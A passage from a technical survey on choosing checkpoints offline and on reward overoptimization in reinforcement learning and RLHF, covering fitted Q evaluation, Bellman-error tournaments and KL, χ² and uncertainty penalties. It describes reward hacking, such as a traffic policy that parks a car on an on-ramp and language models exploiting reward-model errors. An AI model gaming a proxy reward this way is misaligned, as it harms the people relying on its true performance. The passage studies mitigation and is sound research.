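Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, accordingly regard importance sampling as useful only for short tasks. It can work just as badly for a chatbot, even though a response is a single action, because the probability of a response is a product over its words. The average squared importance weight is at least e^KL, where KL is the divergence of the checkpoint from the policy that generated the logged responses. At 10 nats this bound is about 22,000, so 10,000 logged responses would be worth less than one response sampled from the checkpoint.

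### Fitted Q evaluation

Fitted Q evaluation avoids the weights by training a new critic for each checkpoint, while the checkpoint itself stays frozen:

1. Draw a batch of recorded transitions (s, a, r, s′).
2. For each one, compute the target r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′)), where the next action comes from the checkpoint and not from the log.
3. Move Q(s, a) toward the target.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for a fixed number of updates.
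5. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the recorded starting states. This is the estimated return.

The method does not multiply importance ratios, so its variance does not explode with the horizon. It does depend on the network's value estimate for π(s′), an action that the log may not contain. If a checkpoint's policy has moved far from the data, many of these estimates will be for actions missing from the log.

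The developer also has to choose the new critic's size, learning rate and training length. Liu, Zhao and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because the developer wanted the evaluation to make such choices. In their preliminary tests, fitted Q evaluation often diverged on policies trained with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a popular offline method that lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data.

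### Bellman error and its defect

Many training methods produce a critic with every checkpoint, and a developer might test that critic directly. A correct critic satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals the expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. The Bellman error is the average squared gap between the two sides.

The log usually contains only one next state for each state and action, while the equation needs the average over all possible ones. Squaring the gap for the single recorded outcome gives the squared temporal-difference (TD) error. van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write the difference as

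squared TD error = Bellman error + average variance of [r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))] given s and a

The extra term is smaller for a critic that gives all the possible next states similar values, whether or not those values are accurate.

For example, suppose γ = 1 and state S leads with equal probability to state A, where the episode ends with a reward of 10, or state B, where it ends with a reward of 0. Half of the logged transitions start in S, a quarter in A and a quarter in B.

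| Critic | Value of S | Value of A | Value of B | Bellman error | Squared TD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Flattened | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 6.25 |

A developer who picks the critic with the lower squared TD error picks the wrong one, and more data of the same kind would make this mistake more likely. An unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error generally requires two independent outcomes from the same state and action.

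### Ranking 2,560 policies

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested these ideas on ten simulated tasks, which included moving objects with a robot arm and steering a humanoid from camera images. They trained 256 policies per task, varying the network's size, the learning rate, the algorithm and the number of training steps (eight settings from 50,000 to 225,000), so choosing a policy included choosing how long to train. To measure how well each policy actually performed, they ran it for 100 episodes.

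The three algorithms train their critics in the same way but differ in how the policy uses them. Behavior cloning ignores the critic and copies the recorded actions. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) also copies recorded actions but favors those to which the critic assigns high values. D4PG maximizes the critic's value and does nothing to keep the policy near the data.

On every task, the critics learned during training overestimated the policies' returns, most of all for D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG's policies had the highest estimated returns but the lowest actual returns. Refitting the critics with fitted Q evaluation greatly reduced the overestimates for all three algorithms, but D4PG's remained large on the humanoid tasks.

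The refitted critic's average value at the starting states ranked policies best. For behavior cloning and CRR, its rank correlation with the true returns was above 0.9 on most tasks. The best of the five policies with the highest estimates often had a true return close to that of the best policy overall. The average TD error ranked policies poorly, which Paine and colleagues say is because it measures the critic's quality more than the policy's.

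"Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning" concludes that offline selection "is within reach, even in challenging tasks". But the strong results come from algorithms that stay close to the data, where there is less overoptimization to detect. Of the algorithms tested, D4PG comes closest to optimizing a proxy freely, and its policies were ranked poorly on the hardest tasks. The study also does not settle how to choose the settings of fitted Q evaluation. It tested the effect of the number of training steps only on the simpler control tasks, where the results changed little, although one D4PG case eventually diverged.

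Practitioners have adopted the workflow. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) uses historical records to train policies that decide how long buses should wait at stops, and selects among them by their average critic value at the end of training. It then checks the selection in simulation, with 100 episodes per policy.

### When selection is as hard as evaluation

Picking the best policy sounds easier than estimating the return of each one. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that in the worst case it isn't. The proof turns any reliable selector into an evaluator:

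1. Add a new starting state with two actions. One ends the episode with a known reward c, and the other leads into the original task.
2. Offer the selector two candidates, one that takes the reward c and one that enters the task and follows the policy to be evaluated.
3. If the selector prefers the second candidate, the policy is worth about c or more, so raise c. Otherwise lower it.

A selector can estimate a policy's return by repeatedly choosing between that policy and an alternative with a known return. If returns lie between 0 and 100, seven such choices, each halving the remaining range, locate the policy's return to within 1. Selection therefore cannot, in general, require much less data than evaluation. With A actions and H steps, any selector that always works needs on the order of A^(H−1)/ε² logged episodes to come within ε of the best candidate, ignoring logarithmic factors. For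 two actions and 21 steps, A^(H−1) is about a million.

The theorem describes the worst case over environments and sets of candidates. If all the candidates are equally good, any choice is right, however hard they are to evaluate. Checkpoints from one run often fall between these extremes, because neighboring checkpoints differ little and picking the wrong one loses little performance. But the theorem still rules out a selector that works without assumptions about the task or the data.

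Selecting a checkpoint by Bellman error can require less data than off-policy evaluation, but it relies on stricter assumptions. The log must cover the actions of an optimal policy as well as those of the candidates, and at least one candidate critic must be nearly optimal. More data cannot make up for the lack of such a critic. Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues illustrate this with a critic whose values are 100 times the optimal ones. Its policy is optimal because it ranks the actions correctly, but its Bellman error is huge, so selecting by Bellman error picks a noisy critic with a worse policy.

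Their own method, IBES, removes the variance term with a second network g, which learns to predict the TD error δ from the state and action. The random part of δ averages out in the fit, and the average of 2gδ − g² estimates the Bellman error. Because δ is a fixed target for a given critic, this is ordinary supervised learning, so held-out data can determine the size of g without another policy-selection method.

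On two classic control tasks and their randomized versions, IBES often did better than fitted Q evaluation with small samples. Fitted Q evaluation did very well when the log covered all the candidates. When it failed, it had often greatly overestimated one candidate. Using fitted Q evaluation to pick the ten best policies and then IBES to choose among them did consistently well. A developer who can run a few live trials could use them to choose among those ten instead. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to allocate such trials when the policies keep learning during them.

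The results on Atari games were much worse. The candidates were CQL policies that differed in training steps and penalty strength, so selecting among them was close to choosing a checkpoint. Neither method consistently beat a random choice on Breakout and Seaquest. On Breakout, among policies with up to 500,000 steps, IBES tended to pick those with the fewest because their critics' values and errors were still small. Using IBES as a stopping rule would have ended training too early, for a reason unrelated to the policy's quality.

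### Tournaments between critics

Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, estimate a form of Bellman error without fitting a second network. Their method, BVFT, compares the candidate critics in pairs. For critics Q₁ and Q₂, it works as follows:

1. Put two logged state-action pairs in the same group if Q₁ gives them about the same value and Q₂ does too.
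2. Within each group, average the targets r + γ·(highest value at the next state) computed with Q₁.
3. Score Q₁ by how far its values are from these averages.

Averaging over a group removes much of the randomness that inflates the squared TD error. Each critic's final score is its worst result against any other critic. If the optimal critic is among the candidates, it scores zero given enough data, because its values help define the groups in every comparison. BVFT tries several group widths and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

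On five Atari games, BVFT needed about 50,000 logged transitions to match fitted Q evaluation with a million. It also beat the squared TD error almost everywhere, including on tasks with no randomness. The variance term is zero on those tasks, so even an exact Bellman error can evidently be a poor guide to which policy is best.

For simulated robots with continuous actions, however, no method without hyperparameters of its own consistently beat random ranking, because none of the critics from training was close to correct. Zhang and Jiang then refitted the critics with several versions of fitted Q evaluation and used the tournament to choose a version for each policy. This matched or beat the best single version, so the tournament can also be used to tune the evaluator. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so 50 checkpoints need about 2,500.

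Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues also used Atari and found no reliable way to choose among checkpoints. The two experiments used different training algorithms and candidate sets, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they show that a good result on one set of checkpoints guarantees little about another.

### Stopping on the critic's own values

Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that tuning doesn't require estimating the return. They look for signs of trouble in the training curves, much as one compares training and validation loss in supervised learning.

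Their rule is designed for CQL, which minimizes the squared TD error plus

α·(average Q on actions the policy prefers − average Q on recorded actions)

The penalty has the same form as the one in conservative objective models for design. The developer plots the average Q-value on the recorded states and actions. If this average rises and then falls, the run has overfitted, and the developer keeps the latest checkpoint at the peak. If the policy updates more slowly than the critic, the next checkpoint may be better.

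The fall has a cause specific to this objective. The second half of the penalty pushes up the values of recorded actions, so they should grow at first. With long training, the first half makes the values of the policy's preferred actions extremely low, and these low values spread back to the recorded actions because critics learn from their own estimates at the next state. The recorded actions then tend to have the highest values in each state, so the policy drifts back toward the logged behavior and loses its earlier gains.

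The policy ends up too close to the data, which is almost the opposite of exploiting a proxy. With D4PG, a rising critic value often meant that the overestimate was growing. The rule of looking for a peak also assumes that the penalty has become small. A large penalty or TD error is a sign of underfitting, and Kumar and colleagues then recommend changing the model first.

They tested the whole workflow in simulation and on two real robots. On two tasks where the robot initially failed every time, the success rate rose to 70%. The workflow also covers changes to the network and the regularization, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of the stopping rule.

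Outside CQL, picking the critic with the highest average value is unreliable. Zhang and Jiang found that it worked well on Pong and two control tasks but failed catastrophically on Seaquest and Acrobot.

### The best of 50 checkpoints

Suppose a developer has 50 equally good checkpoints and estimates the return of each with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 50 such errors averages 2.25 standard deviations, so the checkpoint with the highest estimate looks about 11 points better than it is. This overestimate averages 7.7 points with 10 checkpoints and 13.7 with 200.

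If the checkpoints are equally good, choosing the one with the highest estimated return does no harm, but its reported score is too high. If they differ, selection is worthwhile despite this bias. For example, when true returns and estimation errors each have a standard deviation of 5, the checkpoint with the highest estimate out of 50 appears 15.9 points above average and is really about 8 points above.

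Picking the checkpoint with the highest estimated return loses more return when some checkpoints are harder to evaluate than others, which happens when training moves the policy away from the logged data. Suppose 25 early checkpoints have a true return of 60 and estimates with a standard error of 2, while 25 late ones have a true return of 50 and a standard error of 10. The highest estimate averages about 64 among the early checkpoints and 70 among the late ones. The developer picks a late checkpoint nearly nine times in ten, and each time gives up 10 points of true return.

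In this example, the estimates are right on average for every checkpoint, and the loss comes only from their unequal noise. A shared upward bias for the late checkpoints, like the one Paine and colleagues saw with D4PG, would increase the loss. If the developer knows each estimate's uncertainty, subtracting a multiple of it before comparing checkpoints helps. Pessimistic training applies the same idea to the policy's objective.

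### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Recent work concentrates on choosing the evaluator. Liu, Zhao and colleagues build candidate critics for a fixed policy by simulating it in altered versions of the true environment, so they control how wrong each candidate is without relying on unstable training. Their selector, LSTD-Tournament, scores critic Qᵢ by the largest value, over all candidates Qₖ, of

|average of Qₖ(s, a) · (TD error of Qᵢ)|

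The TD error is not squared, so its random part averages to zero and the variance term disappears. In pairwise Bellman validation, Van der Laan and colleagues replace Qₖ with the difference between two candidates and subtract a penalty that limits the influence of bad comparison candidates.

They compared the selectors on a simulated Hopper robot, including a version where the log covers the policy's behavior poorly, and on 220 settings from DeepOPE, a public benchmark with four simulated robots. The table shows the average error in the policy's estimated return, in units of return for Hopper and as a fraction of the range of true returns among the benchmark's policies for DeepOPE.

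| Selector | Hopper | Hopper, poor coverage | DeepOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise Bellman validation, unweighted | 1.78 | 5.26 | 0.599 |
| LSTD-Tournament, normalized | 3.09 | 8.04 | 0.597 |
| LSTD-Tournament, unnormalized | 2.46 | 6.50 | 0.587 |
| Squared TD error | 6.75 | 12.02 | 0.733 |

The squared TD error came last in every column. But on DeepOPE, even the critic picked by the best selector was off by well over half the range of returns. The selectors there had to choose among 60 versions of fitted Q evaluation, so they could do no better than the best of those. These errors don't prove that ranking would fail, because an error shared by every checkpoint would leave their order unchanged. However, a developer couldn't trust the estimated return of the chosen checkpoint.

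### How published results choose their policies

Most published offline results don't use any of these methods. According to Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, researchers in most papers tune settings by running the policies in the environment, which the offline setting is supposed to rule out. They give CQL's original experiments as an example. CQL's published scores therefore depend on access to the true measure, and a developer without it should expect lower scores.

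The largest recent study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026), also uses the live environment. They trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets and scored each one by running its final checkpoint for 100 episodes. They aimed to compare well-tuned algorithms fairly, and they describe selection without the environment as a different problem. They fixed the training length in advance at the smallest number of steps after which real reward leveled off on a few test datasets, which was 500,000 steps for critic-based methods on continuous control.

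In their results, returns varied more across settings than across random seeds for 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. Tuning also changed which algorithms performed best.

Omi and colleagues also tested a way to choose settings without any trial on the new task. They took the best 10% of runs on other tasks, where the true return was available, and used the median value of each setting. Scores were scaled so that 1 is the average return in the dataset. Over 25 held-out environments, the average of the middle half of the scores was 0.47 with a standard library's defaults, 0.70 with the transferred settings and 0.93 with full tuning in the live environment. The transferred settings therefore achieved half of the gain from full tuning.

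## Changing the objective instead of stopping

Most of the methods so far accept that the proxy will eventually mislead the policy and look for the right moment to stop. The right moment depends on the learning rate, the random seed and the reward model, so a developer has to find it again for every run. The alternative is to change the objective so that its best policy is a good one, and then train to convergence. Conservative surrogates do this for designs. For policies, most methods subtract a penalty:

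maximize (average proxy score) − λ·(penalty)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the methods differ mainly in what the penalty measures.

### A KL penalty to the starting policy

The usual penalty for language models is the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. When the output is a single response x with proxy score R̂(x), the best policy has an exact formula:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·e^(R̂(x)/λ) / Z

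where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into λ·ln Z − λ·KL(π‖π*), which is largest when π = π*. Training therefore has a definite end point, however long it runs.

That end point can still be a bad policy. With λ = 0.5, a response that scores 2 points higher than another gains a factor of e⁴ (about 55) in relative probability. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 485 million, so the penalty hardly limits the policy.

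### Uncertainty penalties on simulated rollouts

For policies that train inside a learned dynamics model, MOPO and MOReL, two offline methods from 2020, penalize uncertainty instead. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̂(s, a) − λ·u(s, a)

where u is the ensemble's estimate of its own uncertainty. Suppose λ·u(s, a) is always at least as large as the return that the model's error at (s, a) could cost. Then the penalized return in the model never exceeds the real return, and raising it raises a floor under real performance.

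When the ensemble's disagreement at (s, a) passes a threshold, MOReL moves the simulation to an artificial halt state with a large negative reward. MACURA also uses a cutoff, but without a penalty that teaches the policy to avoid uncertain steps.

The lower bound fails where the ensemble's predictions are wrong but its estimated uncertainty is low. The penalty weight is also hard to tune, as Swazinna and colleagues showed when they searched over MOPO's penalties.

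### The minimum over an ensemble

With k reward models, a developer can train on the lowest score, minᵢ R̂ᵢ(x), or on the average score minus λ times the variance. The minimum has no explicit weight like λ, but its penalty grows with k. If the models' errors are independent and normal with standard deviation s, the lowest score is on average 1.03s below the mean with four models, 1.16s with five and 1.87s with twenty.

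*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested both versions with four reward models. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and a gold model with 8 billion parameters supplied the true score. Both versions still overoptimized, which the researchers attribute to errors that all four reward models shared on unfamiliar responses.

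### Caps on each reward component

A total reward often combines several scores, such as one for accuracy and one for style. Dai and colleagues describe a 2023 method by Moskovitz and colleagues that gives each component i a threshold θᵢ, beyond which a higher score stops being useful. The method is called Constrained PPO, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a simplified form, it solves

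maximize Σ μᵢ·(average R̂ᵢ − θᵢ) − KL(π‖π₀)

Each multiplier μᵢ rises while its component is below the threshold and falls while it is above.

With one component, the solution is the starting policy reweighted by e^(μR̂), as under a KL penalty with λ = 1/μ. The designer chooses the threshold instead of λ. With several components, each multiplier adjusts separately, so one score can stay at its cap while another keeps rising.

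In Dai and colleagues' test, the constraint held the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. Many policies have the same average proxy score, and training can move among them. The multipliers also made training unstable. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), which studies limits on harmful responses, such methods satisfy their constraints only on average, and averaging the parameters of a large model is impractical. A developer would therefore still have to choose a checkpoint. The paper instead proposes a fixed penalty, λ·max(excess harm, 0), which applies only when expected harm exceeds the limit.

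### A bound from correlated proxies

None of these penalties comes with a guarantee that a developer can check from ordinary data. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives one from a weaker assumption than a uniform limit on the proxy's error. The paper calls a proxy r-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The proxy can be arbitrarily wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy gives the policy a lower true return than the base policy.

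One example is a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short commutes under normal driving. But a policy trained to increase average speed parks a car on the on-ramp, which keeps highway traffic flowing freely while the drivers behind the parked car wait indefinitely.

The bound uses two quantities:

- p is the policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under the base policy. The returns here are averages per step.
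- χ² measures how far the policy's occupancy measure μ has moved from the base policy's μ₀, both scaled to sum to 1. It is the average of μ/μ₀ − 1 over the states and actions that the new policy visits.

Measuring the true gain in standard deviations of the true reward, Theorem 5.1 states that

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[p − √(1−r²)·√χ²]

This suggests maximizing the proxy return minus λ√χ², with λ = σ√(1−r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy.

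*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* replaces this bound with the exact worst case:

true gain ≥ r·p − √(1−r²)·√(χ² − p²)

The true reward can be written as r times the proxy plus √(1−r²) times a part uncorrelated with the proxy. The proxy part contributes r·p. The uncorrelated part lowers the true reward most when it points directly against the rest of the policy's shift, which has length √(χ² − p²).

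A little algebra shows that the two bounds become positive at the same point:

p/√χ² > √(1−r²)

This is Karwowski and colleagues' angle test with a different measure of distance. The correlation r corresponds to cos θ and the ratio p/√χ² to cos φ. Unlike their angle, r weights each state-action pair by how often the base policy visits it, so a developer can estimate r from a sample of the base policy's behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues also show that if the proxy's average squared error on that behavior is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, r is at least 1 − ε. The developer still needs true scores for the sample, but not for the optimized policy.

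The price is that χ² grows quickly. Best-of-n has χ² = (n−1)²/(2n−1) on a single prompt, so with normally distributed proxy scores the bound guarantees an improvement only at these correlations:

| n | KL, nats | √χ² | Proxy gain p | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 22.3 | 3.2 | 0.99 |

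For a proxy with a correlation of 0.8, the guarantee holds at n = 16 but not at n = 64. Once the guarantee no longer holds, the policy may well still be improving, but the theorem doesn't rule out a loss.

### Occupancy penalties in practice

Penalizing occupancy can catch changes in the states a policy reaches that a penalty on action probabilities misses. For example, in a simulator of diabetes care where the proxy emphasizes the cost of insulin, a policy can give slightly less insulin than the base policy at every step. Its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, the two kinds of penalty are identical.

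The choice of χ² over KL matters for chatbots too. A KL penalty averages the logarithm of how much more likely each response has become, while a χ² penalty averages the ratio itself, minus one. A response that has become 148 times more likely counts as about 5 in the KL average and 147 in the χ² average. A KL penalty therefore protects less well when the proxy greatly overrates a few rare responses.

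Laidlaw and colleagues train a discriminator to estimate the occupancy ratio and subtract a penalty based on this ratio from each reward. They compared penalties in five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds for each penalty at its best weight.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
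| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up far below the base policy. Policies trained with the χ² occupancy penalty beat the base policy on every task. On the glucose task, they recovered most of the gain available from training on the true reward, but on pandemic control they recovered only about a tenth. On the chatbot task, the occupancy penalty had a small advantage over the KL penalty, which was also less reliable. With the KL penalty at its best weight, one of the five seeds produced a model that won only 12% of comparisons with the starting model, while the χ² models all won between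 52% and 54%.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* found that the implementation of Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm updated the discriminator too few times, so the policy still visited states and actions that the base policy never reached, where the guarantee does not hold. Training the discriminator more thoroughly greatly reduced those visits. The paper's own method, which maximizes the exact worst case, had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm and stayed competitive on the true reward. A version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features did best when those features were correct and did worse when the true reward depended on other features.

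### Blocking responses the reward model has never seen

A penalty on distance from the starting policy also penalizes good responses that the reward model could score accurately. Dai and colleagues therefore model the reward model's training data directly. They add a second output to the reward model that learns β(a|s), the probability of each next token a in the training responses, given the text s so far. The value estimates then follow

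Q(s, a) = r + γ·(average Q at the next step) if β(a|s) > 0, and Q(s, a) = Q_min otherwise

where Q_min is the lowest possible return. Tokens that appear in the training data keep their ordinary values, and unsupported tokens become the worst choice available. The researchers prove that, with exact values, each update improves the policy until it reaches the best one that uses only supported tokens.

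The proxy reward model was less reliable on responses with unsupported tokens. It agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs whose responses contained only supported tokens, but on 58.1% of pairs of unsupported responses, not far above chance. Standard training produced more and more unsupported tokens as it overoptimized, while the proposed method kept the number low. With proxies of three sizes, the method's gold score rose along with its proxy score throughout training and ended above those of all five baselines.

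This is good evidence that the method postpones the decline, but finite runs can't show that it prevents it. The proxy is still wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and a policy may learn to exploit those mistakes with further training. Individually ordinary tokens can also form an unusual response, such as a very long one.

### When a penalty is the same as stopping

Suppose each training step multiplies the probability of every response by e^(ηR̂(x)) and rescales the total to 1. This is an idealized form of policy gradient training with step size η. After T steps the policy is

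π(x) = π₀(x)·e^(ηT·R̂(x)) / Z

which is exactly the best policy under a KL penalty with λ = 1/(ηT). With η = 0.01, stopping after 200 steps gives the same policy as training to convergence with λ = 0.5. In this idealized case, a KL penalty can't produce any policy that a well-timed stop would miss.

Real networks share parameters across responses and learn from noisy samples, so the equivalence has to be tested experimentally. Gao and colleagues tested it with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, varying the weight of the KL penalty. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, an effect they describe as "akin to early stopping". At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They set the penalty to zero in their other experiments.

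They caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version, which indirectly slows its drift from the starting policy. This indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and they do not know why.

### When a penalty does something else

A penalty can do better than any stopping point if it separates responses that the proxy scores alike. Suppose a chatbot has three possible responses:

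| Response | Starting probability | Proxy score | True score | Uncertainty penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, better | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, exploit | 0.01 | 1 | −3 | 2 |

Under the idealized training above, B and C always have equal probability because they start equal and score the same. The average true score is −2 times the probability of B, so it falls from the first step and the best stopping point is before training starts. A KL penalty has the same problem at every weight. With the uncertainty penalty, C's score drops to −1 and the policy converges to B, with a true score of 1.

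The benefit comes entirely from the information in the last column. If the ensemble had been equally confident about B and C, its penalty would have done no better than stopping. A χ² penalty doesn't separate B from C either. It raises the probability of high-scoring responses linearly with the proxy score instead of exponentially, so it reaches somewhat different policies, but it still depends only on the proxy score and the starting probability. In longer tasks it uses more information, because it also penalizes unusual states.

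Dai and colleagues found a difference of this kind in practice. With a KL penalty, at several weights, the gold score began to fall at KL distances where it was still rising with their method. The gold score therefore depended on more than KL distance once the objective included information about the reward model's training data.

### Choosing the weight

Each of these methods replaces the choice of a stopping point with the choice of another number.

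| Method | Number to choose | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, Gao and colleagues | λ | Compared several values, then used none |
| Constrained PPO | Thresholds θᵢ | Experiments to find where each proxy score stops being useful |
| Occupancy penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues | λ | Tried 7 to 14 values per penalty on most tasks and reported the one with the best true reward |
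| Worst case over correlated rewards, *Robust Optimization* | r | Grid search for the best worst-case return |
| Supported tokens, Dai and colleagues | Cutoff for β, lowest value | Constants |

The cutoff in the last row is necessary because a neural network rarely assigns a token a probability of exactly zero.

Only the search over r is explicitly designed to avoid using the true reward. However, for any policy with a positive proxy gain, the worst-case return rises with the assumed r, so scoring each policy at its own r favors optimistic assumptions. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful when r is unknown, and says that no principled way to choose r exists. Its chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

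The chatbot experiment shows how much the weight matters. The starting policy's true reward was 16.37.

| Weight λ | True reward, χ² penalty | True reward, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |

Cutting the weight on either penalty to about a third of its best value left the policy worse than the starting one. Raising the weight above its best value did much less harm. Training with the χ² penalty improved on the starting policy over a hundredfold range of weights, but training with the KL penalty did so over only about a threefold range, so a developer who must guess the weight is more likely to get an improvement with χ².

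A strong penalty isn't always safe, though. On the glucose task, the strongest χ² penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried was λ = σ. An exact maximizer of that objective could not do worse than the base policy for any positive correlation. But the trained policy's median true reward was −113.3, compared with −72.6 for the base policy it started from. Estimated occupancies or incomplete optimization must have caused the drop. Stopping that run before its first update would have given a better policy than finishing it.

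## Does true performance rise and then fall?

Waiting for a decline, fitting a curve or searching for the best checkpoint makes sense only if true performance has a peak. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves all have a peak, but Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in true return in only 19.3% of their experiments. Whether a peak exists depends largely on the kind of errors in the proxy.

### Four shapes

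As optimization continues, true performance can keep rising, level off, rise and fall smoothly, or collapse suddenly. The table shows how each shape affects a patience rule.

| Shape | What the patience rule does | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | Stops only by mistake, when noise looks like a decline | All later improvement |
| Plateau | Stops eventually, because noise produces declines | None, unless another rise follows |
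| Single hump | Stops a few checks after the peak | Some wasted computation |
| Sudden collapse | Stops after the collapse | The improvement since the last check before it |

When true performance rises and falls smoothly, the gains shrink before the peak, which gives developers some warning. A collapse may come without warning, so developers can't predict it by extending the curve. A saved checkpoint limits the lost performance if the policy is still in training, but if the policy is already treating patients or running a power grid, the harm happens before the stopping rule can respond.

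### Why noise alone doesn't cause a fall

Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. Let σ_T and σ_E be their standard deviations under the starting policy, and let the error average zero. The responses with proxy score s then have an average true score of

μ + (s − μ)·σ_T²/(σ_T² + σ_E²)

where μ is the average true score of all responses. Each extra point of proxy score brings the same fraction of a point in true score. With σ_T = σ_E = 1 the fraction is one half, so best-of-1,000 raises the proxy score by 4.6 and the true score by 2.3. The gap between the two keeps growing, but the true score never falls. If the true score has a ceiling, it levels off there.

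For the idealized policy trained with a KL penalty of weight λ, which reweights responses by e^(b·proxy) with b = 1/λ, independent errors are even less harmful. Differentiating its average true score with respect to b gives

slope = covariance of the true and proxy scores among the policy's current responses

If the proxy is the true score plus an independent error, the factor e^(b·proxy) splits into one part for the true score and one for the error. The true score and the error therefore stay independent as b grows, and the covariance between the true score and the proxy equals the variance of the true score, which can't be negative. The errors only use up part of the divergence budget. This requires the average of e^(b·error) to be finite, which is true for normal errors at every b.

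For such a policy, true performance therefore falls only if the proxy's errors depend on quality. Among the current responses, the ones the proxy overrates most must be worse than the others, by enough to outweigh what the proxy gets right. For example, a reward model might score overly long answers highly when readers dislike them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) describes a less obvious case, in which errors average zero at every quality level but large errors occur only for mediocre responses. Very high proxy scores then come almost entirely from mediocre responses.

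The true score of best-of-n can fall as n grows, even when the proxy's errors are independent of the true scores. Suppose the true scores have a standard normal distribution and the proxy is perfect, except that a random one in 1,000 responses receives a bonus of 10 points. Once the n draws include a response with the bonus, best-of-n almost always picks it, regardless of its true score.

| n | Average true score |
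|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.37 |
| 3,000 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.24 |

The true score recovers when the draws include many responses with the bonus, because the proxy ranks those responses correctly among themselves. A patience rule would stop near the first peak, which is sensible unless the developer can take 100,000 draws per prompt. The idealized policy with a KL penalty would improve steadily on the same proxy.

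### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if, as x grows, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. The sizes of financial gains and losses often have heavy tails, unlike normal distributions. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy scores of the starting policy's responses have a heavy tail, there are policies that combine an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

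They construct it by raising the probability of all responses with a proxy score above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score at least t, so they add at least c to the average. The cost in KL is approximately

(c/t)·ln[(c/t)/P(t)]

where P(t) is the original probability of a score above t. With a heavy tail, P(t) isn't small enough for the logarithm to keep up with t, so the cost shrinks to zero. The table uses P(t) = 1/t³ and c = 10.

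| t | Share of responses above t | Gain in average proxy score | KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | about 15 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | about 15 | 0.0003 |

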